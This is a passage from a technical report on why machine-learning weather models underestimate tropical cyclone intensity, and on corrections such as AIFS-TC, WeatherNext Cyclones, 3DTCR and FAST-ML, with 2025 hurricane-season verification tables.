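The most obvious possible cause is the 28 km grid, which is too coarse to resolve a hurricane's core. Google DeepMind's paper *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* points out that physics-based models have a similar problem, because predicting intensity requires a fine grid, and running one over the large area that determines a storm's track takes too much computation.

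A coarse output grid cuts off the highest winds, but it can't explain the whole gap between machine-learning and physics-based models. Sahu and colleagues used GFS forecasts from an archive with a 0.5-degree grid, twice as coarse as the machine-learning models' grid, yet the GFS winds were still closer to the observations. The GFS had calculated those storms on a 13 km grid before they were archived, so the grid spacing used to calculate a storm probably matters more than the spacing of the saved output.

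Coarse starting data may add to the problem. Shi and colleagues ran Pangu-Weather from three different sources, and its 48-hour wind errors hardly changed: 15.6 metres per second from ECMWF's analysis, 15.3 from the GFS analysis and 15.8 from ERA5. But Pangu-Weather accepts only a 0.25-degree grid, so all three sources had already lost much of the detail in the storm's core. The test therefore doesn't show how more detailed starting data would affect the errors.

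Gomez and colleagues also point out that most machine-learning models predict only the atmosphere, not the ocean, and they expect this to make intensity harder to represent. A cyclone's winds can bring up colder water from below, which weakens the storm. No experiment has yet measured how much the missing ocean contributes to the underestimate.

### ERA5's own weak cyclones

Cyclones in the training archive, ERA5, are weaker than the real storms. In the Guangdong data, ERA5's winds levelled off at about 35 metres per second for typhoons whose actual winds exceeded 51, so the reanalysis was at least 30% too low for every one of these storms.

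ERA5 pressures are also far too high in the most intense storms. Sun and colleagues required the category 5 storms they tested only to have a pressure below 970 hPa in ERA5, whereas the four strongest typhoons in the Guangdong sample had observed pressures of 900–915 hPa. The gap of more than 50 hPa is only a rough guide to the error because the two samples contain different storms.

Exact figures are hard to give because ERA5 provides the wind at one instant on a grid, while best tracks give the highest sustained wind anywhere in the storm. *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* says this makes any direct conversion difficult. But differences in definition are much too small to explain the whole gap between 51 and 35 metres per second.

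The Guangdong figures can be used to estimate roughly how much of the error comes from the training data and how much from the model. For a typhoon with winds of 60 metres per second, ERA5 would show about 35 and Pangu-Weather would predict about 30. A model that had learned ERA5 perfectly would therefore still be about 25 metres per second too low, and the model itself accounts for the other 5 of Pangu-Weather's 30 metres per second error. The model's contribution can be larger above the surface. While Typhoon Mawar was strengthening in May 2023, Pangu-Weather's peak winds several hundred metres up were about 10 metres per second lower than ERA5's.

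Some networks come closer to ERA5's storm intensities than others. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes a comparison of Aurora and Pangu-Weather, which have the same grid spacing. Aurora's range of storm intensities was closer to ERA5's, while Pangu-Weather had larger biases for the most intense cyclones. Sahu and colleagues also found Aurora the best of their four models and credit its training on six datasets, including operational forecasts as well as ERA5. Aurora also has a different network design, so its advantage could come from the data, the design or both.

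The models' errors resemble those in ERA5, so Sahu and colleagues conclude that the reanalysis's weak storms are a major cause of the bias. The resemblance is suggestive, but smoothing would also make forecast storms too weak, and the researchers did not try to separate the two causes.

### The rarity of strong storms

Strong cyclones are rare in the training data and small. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* cites an estimate that cyclones of all strengths cover about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. The intense core of one storm covers perhaps a dozen of the roughly one million points on a 0.25-degree grid.

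Training therefore gives a network little reward for predicting the core accurately. Suppose the network's winds are 10 metres per second too weak at 12 points in the core and typically wrong by 1 metre per second everywhere else. The core adds about 0.001 to a mean squared error of 1, so correcting it completely would improve the score by about a tenth of one per cent, and only at times when such a storm existed.

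Sun and colleagues' experiment, which removed strong cyclones from the training data, shows how much a network depends on having some examples of them. It is less clear that ordinary models have too few examples. FourCastNet reached ERA5's version of category 5 when trained on the full archive, and an ECMWF model described below learned to deepen storms realistically after fine-tuning on only about six years of analyses. A shortage of examples probably matters more for unusual behaviour, such as very rapid intensification, than for strong storms in general.

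### Training on squared error

A network trained to minimize squared error scores better when it weakens any feature whose position it cannot predict, and a cyclone's core is an extreme case. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, tested how much this matters by changing GraphCast's error measure while keeping its design and grid.

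They began by splitting each map into waves of different lengths. If F is the strength of the waves of one length in the forecast, O their strength in reality, and r how well the two line up, then

squared error = (F − O)² + 2 × F × O × (1 − r)

A network can reduce the second term simply by weakening the waves, which lowers F. The new measure closes off that option:

adjusted error = (F − O)² + 2 × (the larger of F² and O²) × (1 − r)

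Suppose the real waves have strength 1 and r is 0.6. A forecast at full strength scores 0.80 on both squared error and adjusted error. If the network weakens the waves to 0.6, the squared error falls to 0.64 but the adjusted error rises to 0.96. Under the adjusted error, a forecast that already has the right strength can improve its score only by placing the waves more accurately.

Subich and colleagues used this measure to fine-tune the operational version of GraphCast on ECMWF analyses from 2016 to 2021, which took about 26 GPU-days, and tested it on 2022. Fine-tuning reduced the shortest wavelength that the forecasts represented realistically from 1,250 km to 160 km. The original GraphCast's cyclones became weaker relative to observations as lead time increased, but the fine-tuned version's cyclones stayed about as strong as those in HRES.

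This is good evidence that squared error makes the bias grow during a forecast. The original model was trained on the same analyses, so better data can't explain the improvement, though the new version received some extra training. Part of the bias remains. HRES's cyclones are themselves too weak, and a wavelength of 160 km is still much wider than a hurricane's eye.

NOAA has since changed AIGFS along the same lines. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) announced that from 27 July 2026 a new version would replace squared error at grid points with a measure based on waves. It states that this and other changes improve cyclone intensity forecasts, but gives no figures. Another change, which may matter a good deal for cyclones, is that training now scores wind speed and direction instead of the eastward and northward parts of the wind. Those parts have opposite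 signs on opposite sides of an eye, so a blurred forecast can average them to almost nothing, while an average of the speeds stays high.

### Rollout training and ECMWF's experiment

The most informative experiment on these causes came from ECMWF, the Royal Meteorological Institute of Belgium and Ghent University in January 2026. Philippé and colleagues tested how much of the underestimation comes from rollout, in which a network trains on its own successive forecasts. They used three models with nearly the same design as AIFS Single.

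The team trained all three models on ERA5, then fine-tuned two of them on ECMWF's operational analyses, one in single six-hour steps and the other with rollout to 72 hours. The fine-tuning data ended a year earlier than for the operational model so that the team could test on storms from 2022 to 2024.

Every forecast started from the same operational analysis, and the team compared the models on the same cases from around the world, using best tracks as the reference.

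| Training | Track, compared with the IFS | Central pressure, compared with the IFS |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 only | About as accurate | Clearly too weak from 12 hours |
| ERA5, then analyses with rollout | Much more accurate | Much too weak, and less accurate |
| ERA5, then analyses without rollout | More accurate, with most of the same gain | About as accurate, and better after 36 hours |

The last two rows differ only in rollout, so rollout must account for most of the difference in pressure. The model without rollout used a squared-error measure, a coarse grid and ERA5 as its main training data, yet it beat the 9 km physics-based IFS on central pressure in forecasts a day and a half or more ahead. Therefore, none of those three features is enough on its own to make a model's central pressures worse than the IFS's.

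Comparing the first and last rows is almost as useful, though Philippé and colleagues emphasize it less. Both models were trained only on single steps, but the one also trained on operational analyses, whose cyclones are stronger than ERA5's, had much less bias. This supports the view that models produce weak storms because ERA5's are weak, and suggests that a fairly short period of training on better data can partly correct the problem. However, fine-tuning also gives a model extra training and adapts it to the analyses it starts from, so the stronger storms in the data may not explain all of the improvement.

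Forecasts of Cyclone Mocha, which struck Myanmar in May 2023, illustrate the differences. Four days ahead, the model without rollout predicted a central pressure of 946 hPa for a time about a day before landfall, close to the observed 944 hPa. The IFS predicted 959 hPa and the model with rollout predicted 971 hPa. The pressure field around the centre in the most accurate forecast was broadly similar to the IFS's, so the model had not simply lowered the pressure at the centre. Mocha was a favourable example, and the averages over three years are better evidence.

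The model was less accurate on the large-scale flow without rollout, though still better than the IFS. A weather service that runs a single model would therefore have to give up some everyday accuracy to get realistic cyclones. But a ten-day forecast takes only minutes, so a service could instead run one version for general weather and another for storms.

Philippé and colleagues' result is limited to errors in central pressure. The grid restricts maximum wind more severely, because the strongest winds blow in a narrow ring. The result is also relative to the IFS, which forecast typhoon winds much less accurately than the GFS in the Guangdong data.

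Rollout seems to weaken forecast storms because of the error measure used in training. Subich and colleagues found that a coarser version of GraphCast smoothed its forecasts more at longer lead times as its training sequences grew to 72 hours. Their sharper version of GraphCast also trained on 72-hour sequences, but with the adjusted error measure, and its storms kept their strength.

### Ensembles still have weak peaks

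Smoothing does not seem to be the only reason for the underestimates. Machine-learning ensembles such as GenCast and FGN avoid most of it, but *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, an October 2026 test on 178 cyclones that reached hurricane strength, finds that the cyclones in their individual forecasts are still too weak.

The first part compared GenCast and FourCastNet 3, both trained only on ERA5, using 125 storms from 2021 to 2023. GenCast's CRPS was about 1% better over the whole globe, and its advantage was 3–5 percentage points larger in the regions around cyclones. But its peak winds were biased further below ERA5's than FourCastNet 3's were in forecasts up to about six days ahead.

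These two findings are compatible. The local CRPS combines seven variables, including pressure and winds well above the ground, and averages them over every grid point in the region, whereas the peak wind is the value at one point. A model can therefore get a better local CRPS by placing the storm and its surroundings more accurately, while still underestimating the strongest winds. Anyone who uses local CRPS to choose a model for wind warnings could choose the wrong one.

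The second part covered 53 storms from 2025 and used the operational versions of GenCast and FGN, which were fine-tuned on ECMWF's analyses. For about 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored, FGN assigned a higher probability to the observed positions than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did. Both machine-learning ensembles also located the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure better. But their peak winds were too low compared with the analyses for much of the forecast, while the physics-based ensemble's bias stayed within 10%.

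Averaging the members cannot explain the underestimation, because the test takes the highest wind in each member before averaging. Smoothing within members is probably not the main cause either, because these models keep so much detail. The forecast winds and pressures were closer to ERA5's than to those of the analyses used for fine-tuning, which suggests that the longer first stage of training, on ERA5, still had an influence. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* cautions that this resemblance does not prove that ERA5 is the cause.

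This result is hard to reconcile with ECMWF's experiment, in which fine-tuning on analyses without rollout made central-pressure forecasts as good as the IFS's, but the two tests differed. The ensemble forecasts began 12 hours before the first recorded wind in each storm's best track, so the models had to develop the cyclone almost from nothing, whereas ECMWF tested storms that already existed. The average peak wind in the reference analyses was also only 19.5 metres per second, so the ensemble test is better evidence about cyclones in their weaker stages than about major hurricanes. How long each model was trained on the analyses may also matter. Nobody has yet trained the same ensemble in several ways, as ECMWF did with its single-forecast model.

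### What the models get right about storm structure

A cyclone's low pressure comes from its warm core, a column of heated air that weighs less than the air around it. In the storms that Sahu and colleagues studied, all four machine-learning models produced a warm core at about the right height, so they reproduced more than the low surface pressure. In the North Indian Ocean, the core was 2–3 °C warmer than its surroundings in these models, compared with 3–4 °C in ERA5 and more than 4 °C in the GFS.

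Other parts of the storm were correspondingly weak. In most of the models, the air converging near the surface, which feeds the rising motion, did so less strongly than in ERA5. The models did reproduce the link between lower pressure and stronger wind. They also reproduced the pattern in which winds carry the storm's rotation along, which largely determines where a cyclone moves. Sahu and colleagues attribute the good track forecasts to this.

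Shi and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather's forecasts of Typhoon Mawar had a calm eye, a ring of strong wind around it, and the fastest winds at the right height. But compared with ERA5, the wind was too strong in the eye and too weak in the ring, which is what blurring would produce. The shortfall was over 8 metres per second in the lower part of the storm and about 4 near the top. The warm core was also patchy and too weak. Pangu-Weather brought about as much water vapour into the storm as the physics-based models did, so a lack of moisture was not the cause.

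Pangu-Weather also put the strongest winds of Typhoons Mawar and Doksuri in the northeast of each storm and the weakest in the southwest, as ERA5 and the IFS did. The GFS, which forecast maximum wind most accurately, had a different pattern. ERA5's pattern may be wrong, and a model trained on ERA5 has an advantage when it is judged against ERA5.

The ensembles also link wind and pressure realistically. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* found a rank correlation between peak wind and lowest pressure of −0.83 in FGN's forecasts and −0.84 in GenCast's, close to the −0.88 in ECMWF's analyses. FGN's result is more surprising because the model was trained on a score calculated separately for each variable and place, with no check that wind and pressure agree. However, a rank correlation does not measure whether the wind is right for a given pressure, and the earlier FourCastNet did not keep the forces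 in balance near the centre of its cyclones.

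## How far can the cyclone intensity error be repaired?

Developers can cheaply remove most of the average error in a machine-learning model's cyclone winds. A correction added to ECMWF's AIFS cut its wind error for the storms of 2025 from about 29 knots to 11. The corrected forecasts were about as accurate as those from Google DeepMind's cyclone model and, in the two ocean basins the NHC covers, the NHC's official forecasts. The remaining error is largest in storms that strengthen very quickly, for which all three sets of forecasts were about 20 knots too low.

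Fine-tuning the AIFS without rollout, which Philippé and colleagues tested, deepens the storms the model forecasts on its own grid. Most other repairs leave the storm on the grid too weak and get its intensity another way.

### Correcting the finished forecast

*AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) estimates the error in a finished AIFS Single forecast of a cyclone's intensity. A tracking program first finds the storm in the forecast and records its position, maximum wind and central pressure. The system then extracts the wind, temperature, humidity and pressure-surface heights around the storm at four levels, from about 1.5 to 12 km up. It adds the storm's latest observed position and intensity, and reduces all this to 112 numbers.

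Two kinds of machine learning turn this material into a correction. One is a set of boosted decision trees, in which each tree asks a short series of yes-or-no questions about the 112 numbers and learns to reduce the error left by the trees before it. The other is a convolutional network, which passes small filters over the maps around the storm to pick out patterns, and also uses 33 of the numbers. The system blends the two:

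corrected wind = AIFS wind + 0.6 × trees' correction + 0.4 × network's correction

If the AIFS predicts 50 knots, the trees suggest adding 45 and the network suggests adding 55, the corrected forecast is 50 + (0.6 × 45) + (0.4 × 55) = 99 knots. Each suggested correction is the average from five versions of the model, each trained with a different fifth of the storms left out. A separate set of models corrects pressure, which makes 20 models in all. During training, errors in cases of rapid intensification counted double.

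The correction was trained on storms from 2016 to 2024 and tested on storms from 2025. Seven of the nine training years were also in the AIFS's own training data, so the AIFS may have forecast those storms slightly better than it forecasts new ones. If so, the correction was trained on errors that were a little too small, and the 2025 results already reflect any resulting loss of accuracy.

The table's figures are averages over forecasts from 12 hours to seven days ahead for 70 storms worldwide. FNV3 is Google DeepMind's cyclone model as it ran in 2025, and the table uses its ensemble mean.

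| | AIFS | AIFS-TC | FNV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, maximum wind (knots) | 28.9 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| Bias, maximum wind (knots) | −28.8 | −1.9 | −4.2 |
| Mean absolute error, central pressure (hPa) | 11.6 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| Bias, central pressure (hPa) | +10.2 | +1.5 | +3.4 |

Almost every raw AIFS forecast was too weak, so a large part of the correction is adding the right amount of wind. The correction cut the wind error by 63% but the pressure error by only 32%, as one would expect if the coarse grid limits maximum wind more than it limits pressure. The errors of AIFS-TC and FNV3 do not differ by a statistically significant amount, but AIFS-TC's biases are significantly smaller.

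The correction works better in some regions than in others, even when the global bias is near zero. In the Southern Hemisphere, AIFS-TC's winds were still 9.7 knots too low on average and FNV3's were 11.0 knots too low, while in the western Pacific AIFS-TC's were 1.5 knots too high. Two such different methods are unlikely to share an error of about ten knots by coincidence, but one year of southern storms is too little data to show the cause.

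Allen and colleagues checked whether the system would hold up in daily use. Their main test started from best-track intensities, and using the estimates available in real time instead raised the error by at most 0.3 knots. The AIFS forecast also arrives too late for the NHC's deadline, so they retrained the correction to work from a forecast 12 hours old, again with no significant change. No version exists yet for a six-hour delay, which is closer to what the NHC would use. The comparison includes only cases for which every system had a forecast, so the AIFS was not penalized when the tracking program lost a storm in its forecast.

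Claude Fable 5, an AI coding agent, built nearly all of the system in a few hours after Allen described the goal, the permitted data and the scoring in ordinary language. The agent downloaded the best tracks, devised the 112 numbers, wrote and trained the models and ran the tests. It tended to overcomplicate things, so Allen had it simplify its first solution, and accuracy did not fall. The researchers then checked the results, and they have published the code. A weather service that wants a similar correction for another model may therefore need a cyclone specialist more than a team of programmers.

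ECMWF had a prototype correction by July 2026. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, show that it strengthens both single and ensemble forecasts of Hurricane Fausto in the eastern Pacific. They plan to run it in real time and evaluate it with specialist forecasters, for example at Météo-France. Keeping the correction separate from the weather model lets ECMWF develop it independently. But a correction fitted to the errors of one version of the AIFS may not suit the next, and ECMWF replaces the AIFS fairly often.

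### What a correction can learn

A correction needs some evidence of how much wind to add. The storm's present strength provides some, since a storm with winds of 100 knots today will probably still be strong tomorrow. *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* tested whether machine-learning forecasts add anything to this. It compared corrections that used forecasts from Pangu-Weather or FourCastNetV2 with the same corrections given only the weather at the start of the forecast. Both predicted the change from the observed intensity. The corrections that used the forecasts did better, and even a simple linear formula could draw useful information from the forecasts. A forecast can therefore get a storm's winds badly wrong and still contain information about how the storm will develop.

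The corrections gained little from detailed maps. The linear formula and a small neural network both used nine numbers, including the strongest wind and lowest pressure in the forecast, the lead time and the storm's current intensity, while larger networks received whole maps. On Pangu-Weather forecasts of storms from 2020, the small network had the best continuous ranked probability score (CRPS, where lower is better), at 0.31 on a standardised scale. The two map-based designs scored 0.33 and 0.38, and the linear formula scored 0.44.

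The map-based networks overfitted their training storms. One scored 0.23 on those storms but 0.44 on storms held back to check it (lower is better), and none of the usual remedies fixed this. Five years of cyclones are evidently too few to learn reliable patterns from large maps. AIFS-TC was trained on nine years and uses much smaller maps centred on the storm, which should help, but it still gives more weight to the trees than to the convolutional network.

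The choice of weather model also made little difference. With the small network, the score was 0.31 for Pangu-Weather and 0.32 for FourCastNetV2. This suggests that the corrections are based on broad features that both models predict about equally well, and on how strong storms in such surroundings usually become. Two storms that look alike on a 28 km grid will get nearly the same correction, even if one has a compact core that is about to intensify. Cyclone Claudia, which formed near Australia in January 2020, may be an example. In the five-day forecasts, its peak intensity was outside the range that the small network predicted as likely.

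### A model trained on cyclone records

Google DeepMind built the intensity forecast into the weather model itself. The model, WeatherNext Cyclones, is a version of FGN, the company's ensemble model. The company's *WeatherNext* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Nature* on 6 August, describes training a single network on both nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and the records of nearly 5,000 cyclones in IBTrACS.

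According to the model card in Hugging Face's *WeatherNext Cyclones*, written for an outside adaptation of the released model, the network predicts the usual weather maps and 16 extra cyclone quantities at every six-hour step. These are whether a cyclone is present, its maximum wind, its central pressure, the distance from the centre to the strongest winds, and how far winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots extend in each of four directions.

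The network therefore forecasts maximum wind as a separate output from the wind map. Training compares this output with the best track, so the network can give 130 knots for a storm whose mapped winds are far weaker. This helps to explain why FGN's cyclones were too weak in the October 2026 test on 178 storms, which used the mapped winds, while FNV3 had a bias of only −4.2 knots in the comparison with AIFS-TC. A wave or storm surge forecast that uses the wind map from such a model would still be based on the weaker winds.

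The extra outputs do not feed into the next step, so any information the network carries forward about a storm's strength must pass through the coarse weather maps. Alet and colleagues also trained FGN with rollout, on sequences of up to eight steps, and found this helpful but not essential. Rollout made cyclones much too weak in ECMWF's experiment, but it probably does less harm in FGN because the CRPS does not reward a blurred storm as squared error does.

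The team tested the model mainly on cyclones from 2023 and 2024, and for each year used a version trained only on earlier years. Its three-day forecasts had an average position error of around 100 km and an average intensity error of around 11 knots. Google DeepMind says the model gains more than a day of accuracy over other leading models for track, intensity and the extent of strong winds, so its three-day forecasts are about as accurate as their two-day forecasts.

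A one-day gain in lead time represents a larger reduction in error when errors grow quickly from day to day. Track errors grow quickly. Google DeepMind's *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025) reports that its model's five-day positions in the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific were on average 140 km closer to the truth than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a gain of a day and a half. Intensity errors grow slowly. In the Guangdong test, the GFS's wind error grew by only about 2 knots between the second and third days, so reducing the third-day error by about 2 knots would have counted as gaining a day. Such gains are also averages over many storms, so they do not mean that every warning can go out a day earlier.

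Google DeepMind equates the gain with a decade of progress. Ferran Alet, who helped develop the model, told Hunt (2026) in an interview for *Ask a Scientist* that forecasters have historically gained about one day of accuracy every ten years. The decade figure is therefore the extra day converted at that rate and isn't separate evidence for the gain.

In the 2025 tests, the model had a lower average intensity error than HAFS, NOAA's regional hurricane model. This result is more impressive than most because HAFS is much harder to beat on intensity than the IFS. The developers ran these tests themselves, but a group at Colorado State University also evaluated the model before the 2025 season and found its skill comparable to or greater than that of the best operational models. The group's scientists and several from the NHC later co-authored the *Nature* paper.

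Nobody yet fully understands how the model does this with 28 km cells, which have roughly a hundred times the area of a regional hurricane model's cells. A smaller version with 111 km cells also performs well, even though it cannot represent an eye. The most likely explanation is that a storm's surroundings, such as the warmth of the sea, the moisture of the air and the winds aloft, largely determine how strong it becomes. A network can learn that relationship from thousands of past storms without simulating the core. The results from the 111 km version and from a small network with nine numbers fit this explanation but don't prove it.

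WeatherNext Cyclones ran live in the 2025 hurricane season under the label FNV3. The NHC adjusts the model's forecasts to fit its own forecast times and labels that version GDMI. WeatherNext 2, which went into operation in October 2025, has the same design but was trained separately and also predicts winds 100 metres above the ground. Google released both models openly in August 2026. The cyclone model produced 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and now produces 1,000. Google still uses it to track storms on its public forecast site, and shows WeatherNext 2 and 3 for general weather.

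### Hybrids that keep some of the physics

A service that already runs a physics-based hurricane model can keep it for the storm's core and take the large-scale winds from a machine-learning model. The usual method, called nudging, adds a small pull at each time step:

rate of change = rate from the physics + (machine-learning value − current value) / τ

The pull acts only on broad features of the flow, and τ sets its strength. If the steering wind is 10 metres per second in the physics-based model and 13 in the machine-learning forecast, a τ of 12 hours adds 0.25 metres per second to the physics-based model's wind in the first hour. The cyclone's core still develops according to the model's equations. The Chinese system that steers a physics-based model towards FuXi works this way. The method improves the track but saves no computing, and it does not correct errors in how the physics-based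 model simulates the core.

In *3DTCR*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use a physics-based model beforehand to make training data. They ran WRF, a regional model, on a 3 km grid in boxes centred on past cyclones, then trained a network to turn a coarse picture of a storm into the detailed one. At forecast time, the network turns random noise into a storm core that fits FuXi's forecast. The coarse and detailed storms share the same centre during training, which avoids the double penalty and weakens the incentive to blur the storm.

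The team tested the method on 2,242 forecasts of up to five days ahead for the western North Pacific in 2024. Maximum wind figures are in metres per second, and those for 3DTCR and HRES are calculated from the percentage improvements that Liu and colleagues report.

| | RMSE | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| FuXi | 21.5 | −17.1 |
| HRES | About 15.0 | About −9.4 |
| 3DTCR | About 13.6 | About −6.7 |
| WRF simulations used as the training target | 11.2 | −4.8 |

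3DTCR closes about three-quarters of the gap in RMSE between FuXi and the WRF simulations. It is unlikely to do much better than WRF, because it is trained to reproduce WRF's storms, which are themselves too weak. Its RMSE of 13.6 metres per second, or 26 knots, is also large compared with the mean absolute error of 9.8 knots that AIFS-TC achieved in the western Pacific in 2025. The two results use different error measures, years and underlying weather models, but correcting intensity directly, as AIFS-TC does, looks like the better method when intensity is the only quantity being forecast.

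3DTCR instead reconstructs the whole storm. In its forecasts of Typhoon Kong-rey, which struck Taiwan in October 2024, it produced a calm eye, a sharp, lopsided ring of strong wind, and air flowing in near the surface and out at the top. It takes about three minutes to produce five days of such fields on one graphics processor, whereas WRF needs about 400 hours on 32 processor cores to simulate the whole basin at that resolution. The storm's path still comes from FuXi, and the rebuilt core doesn't feed back into FuXi's forecast, so a stronger storm at day 2 doesn't affect the forecast for day 3.

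Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *FAST-ML*, keep the equations during the forecast but use far fewer of them. Their starting point is FAST, a model that treats a cyclone as a heat engine and follows two quantities, the maximum wind v and the moisture of the core m, which lies between 0 and 1:

rate of change of v = k × [αβVp²m³ − (1 − γm³)v²]

rate of change of m = k × [(1 − m)v − χSm]

Vp is the strongest wind that the warmth of the sea and the conditions in the air above it could sustain. S is the wind shear, the difference in wind between low and high levels, which tilts the storm and lets outside air in. χ measures how dry this outside air is. The factor α allows for the storm cooling the sea beneath it, β and γ depend mainly on temperatures, and k sets how fast the storm changes. Without shear or ocean cooling, m rises to 1 and the wind settles at Vp.

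With shear, the second equation balances when m = v / (v + χS). If χS is 10 metres per second, m settles at 0.83 in a storm with winds of 50 metres per second, and the energy supply, which depends on m³, falls by 42%. In a storm with winds of 20 metres per second, m settles at 0.67 and the supply falls by 70%. Weak storms are therefore much more sensitive to dry air, and a modest error in χS can determine whether a forecast storm intensifies or decays.

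FAST calculates χ and S from fixed formulas. FAST-ML replaces these formulas with a network that estimates both from the winds, temperature and humidity within about 1,000 km of the storm. FAST's equations still calculate the storm's wind. The training program runs the equations forward, compares the resulting intensity with the best track, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. For Atlantic storms, FAST-ML's CRPS at 60 hours was about 31% lower than the original FAST's. FAST-ML also nearly halved the share of false alarms among forecasts of rapid intensification, without missing more real cases.

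Xiao and colleagues describe FAST-ML's forecasts as comparable to FNV3's for selected storms. That comparison favours FAST-ML because the model took each storm's surroundings from ERA5, which includes weather from after the forecast started. A fair test would use their operational set-up, which takes the surroundings from forecasts by GEFS, the US physics-based ensemble.

### The error that remains in rapid intensification

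The raw AIFS fails most completely on rapid intensification, and the correction also removes the most error in these cases. The table gives Allen and colleagues' results, in knots, for the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific in 2025.

| | AIFS | AIFS-TC | FNV3 | Official forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, all cases | 35.3 | 11.0 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Bias, all cases | −35.3 | −3.2 | −4.5 | +0.6 |
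| Mean absolute error, rapid intensification | 71.1 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 20.1 |
| Bias, rapid intensification | −71.1 | −19.5 | −23.0 | −19.7 |

When a cyclone intensifies rapidly, the errors of AIFS-TC, FNV3 and the official forecast are about twice as large as usual, and nearly all of the error is underestimation. Every system put Hurricane Melissa's peak too low in the forecasts that Allen and colleagues show. ECMWF's article on AIFS-TC gives the model's error in rapid intensification as about 23 knots, while the paper gives 20.9. Both figures are close to the errors of FNV3 and the official forecast.

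Adding 20 knots to the forecasts would not fix this. Suppose that under certain conditions three storms in ten gain 40 knots in a day and the other seven gain 10. A forecaster who knows these odds and wants the smallest squared error would predict the average gain, 19 knots. That forecast is 21 knots too low for the three storms that intensify rapidly and 9 too high for the rest, but has no bias on average. The official forecasts in the table follow this pattern, with almost no bias overall but a large one in the cases selected because they intensified.

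Part of the shortfall therefore comes from how the cases were chosen, and no correction that produces a single best estimate can remove it. Reducing it requires information that distinguishes the three storms from the seven in advance. Allen and colleagues suggest adding satellite images and measurements of upper-ocean heat, which are known to help predict intensity but which AIFS-TC does not use.

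There is also too little evidence to rank the systems. Forecasts of the same storm share many of the same errors, so Allen and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole storms. For rapid intensification, the 95% range for AIFS-TC's error is 14.8 to 29.3 knots, which includes the average errors of both FNV3 and the official forecast. All the results for category 5 winds come from two storms. In a sample this small, a real difference of several knots may not be statistically significant.

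Testing on a single year also adds uncertainty, because storms are harder to predict in some seasons than in others, and 2025 was unusually difficult in the Atlantic. *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* also relied on one year, 2020, and 3DTCR's main test covers one year in one ocean. WeatherNext Cyclones has the broadest testing, covering two years of past storms and a live season.

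Single-number scores also understate an ensemble's value in these cases. FNV3's figures in the table are for the mean of its members, which will look moderate even if a third of them show explosive strengthening. ECMWF intends to extend AIFS-TC to its ensemble, which could let forecasters give the chance of rapid intensification rather than a single wind speed.

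## How have the models done in real hurricane seasons?

A live season is a cleaner test than any benchmark because developers cannot train or tune a model on storms that have not formed yet. Google DeepMind's cyclone model has now been tested in two. In 2025 it predicted the paths of Atlantic and eastern Pacific storms more accurately than any other individual model, and at most lead times more accurately than the NHC's official forecast. Its track forecasts were still ahead in mid-October 2026. Its intensity forecasts in 2025 were about as accurate as the official ones in the Atlantic and somewhat less accurate in the eastern Pacific.

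The NHC's figures list the model as GDMI, the time-adjusted mean of its ensemble. Google updated its storm-tracking program in September 2025, so the season's averages include forecasts from before and after the change. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the update seemed to improve forecasts before Hurricane Melissa in October.

### Tracks in 2025

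The table gives average position errors from Cangialosi and colleagues, in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km). HCCA, the NHC's main corrected consensus, is a weighted blend of several models with their known biases removed. HAFS-A is one of two versions of NOAA's regional hurricane model.

| | Atlantic, 24 h | 72 h | 120 h | Eastern Pacific, 24 h | 72 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
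| GDMI | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 27.3 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| HCCA | 31.3 | 87.4 | 162.4 | 26.3 | 57.3 | 121.3 |
| IFS | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 35.1 | 71.0 | 136.1 |
| HAFS-A | 45.1 | 107.1 | 180.2 | 32.7 | 85.4 | 163.1 |
| GFS | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 30.0 | 78.2 | 159.1 |
| Number of forecasts | 170 | 103 | 59 | 157 | 87 | 49 |

Cangialosi and colleagues describe GDMI's lead over the official forecast in the Atlantic as slight. The lead is slight in skill percentages, at about 77% to 72% three days ahead, but looks larger in distance, with GDMI's errors 15–18% smaller from 24 to 72 hours. It had almost disappeared by day 4, and at day 5 HCCA and the official forecast were both a little better than GDMI.

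In the eastern Pacific, the pattern was reversed. GDMI and the official forecast were about equally accurate up to 36 hours, but GDMI was more accurate after that, with errors 27% smaller at four days and 22% smaller at five. It had this advantage even though the NHC's own Pacific track forecasts set accuracy records that year at every lead time from 24 to 120 hours.

However, forecasters could see GDMI's forecasts while they worked and often moved the official track towards them, so the official errors would probably have been larger without GDMI.

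The physics-based models differed from each other at least as much as they differed from GDMI, Google's model. In five-day forecasts for the Atlantic, the IFS was as accurate as GDMI, while the GFS's error was twice as large. According to Local 10, this was the GFS's worst hurricane season in over two decades, largely because its forecasts had Melissa turning away from Jamaica too early.

### Intensity in 2025

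The next table gives average errors in maximum wind, in knots. The baseline is Decay-SHIFOR5, the NHC's simple statistical forecast.

| | Atlantic, 24 h | 72 h | 120 h | Eastern Pacific, 24 h | 72 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDMI | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 | 8.6 | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| Official forecast | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| HCCA | 9.2 | 17.7 | 21.3 | 7.2 | 11.3 | 14.1 |
| HAFS-A | 10.7 | 16.2 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 13.8 | 12.0 |
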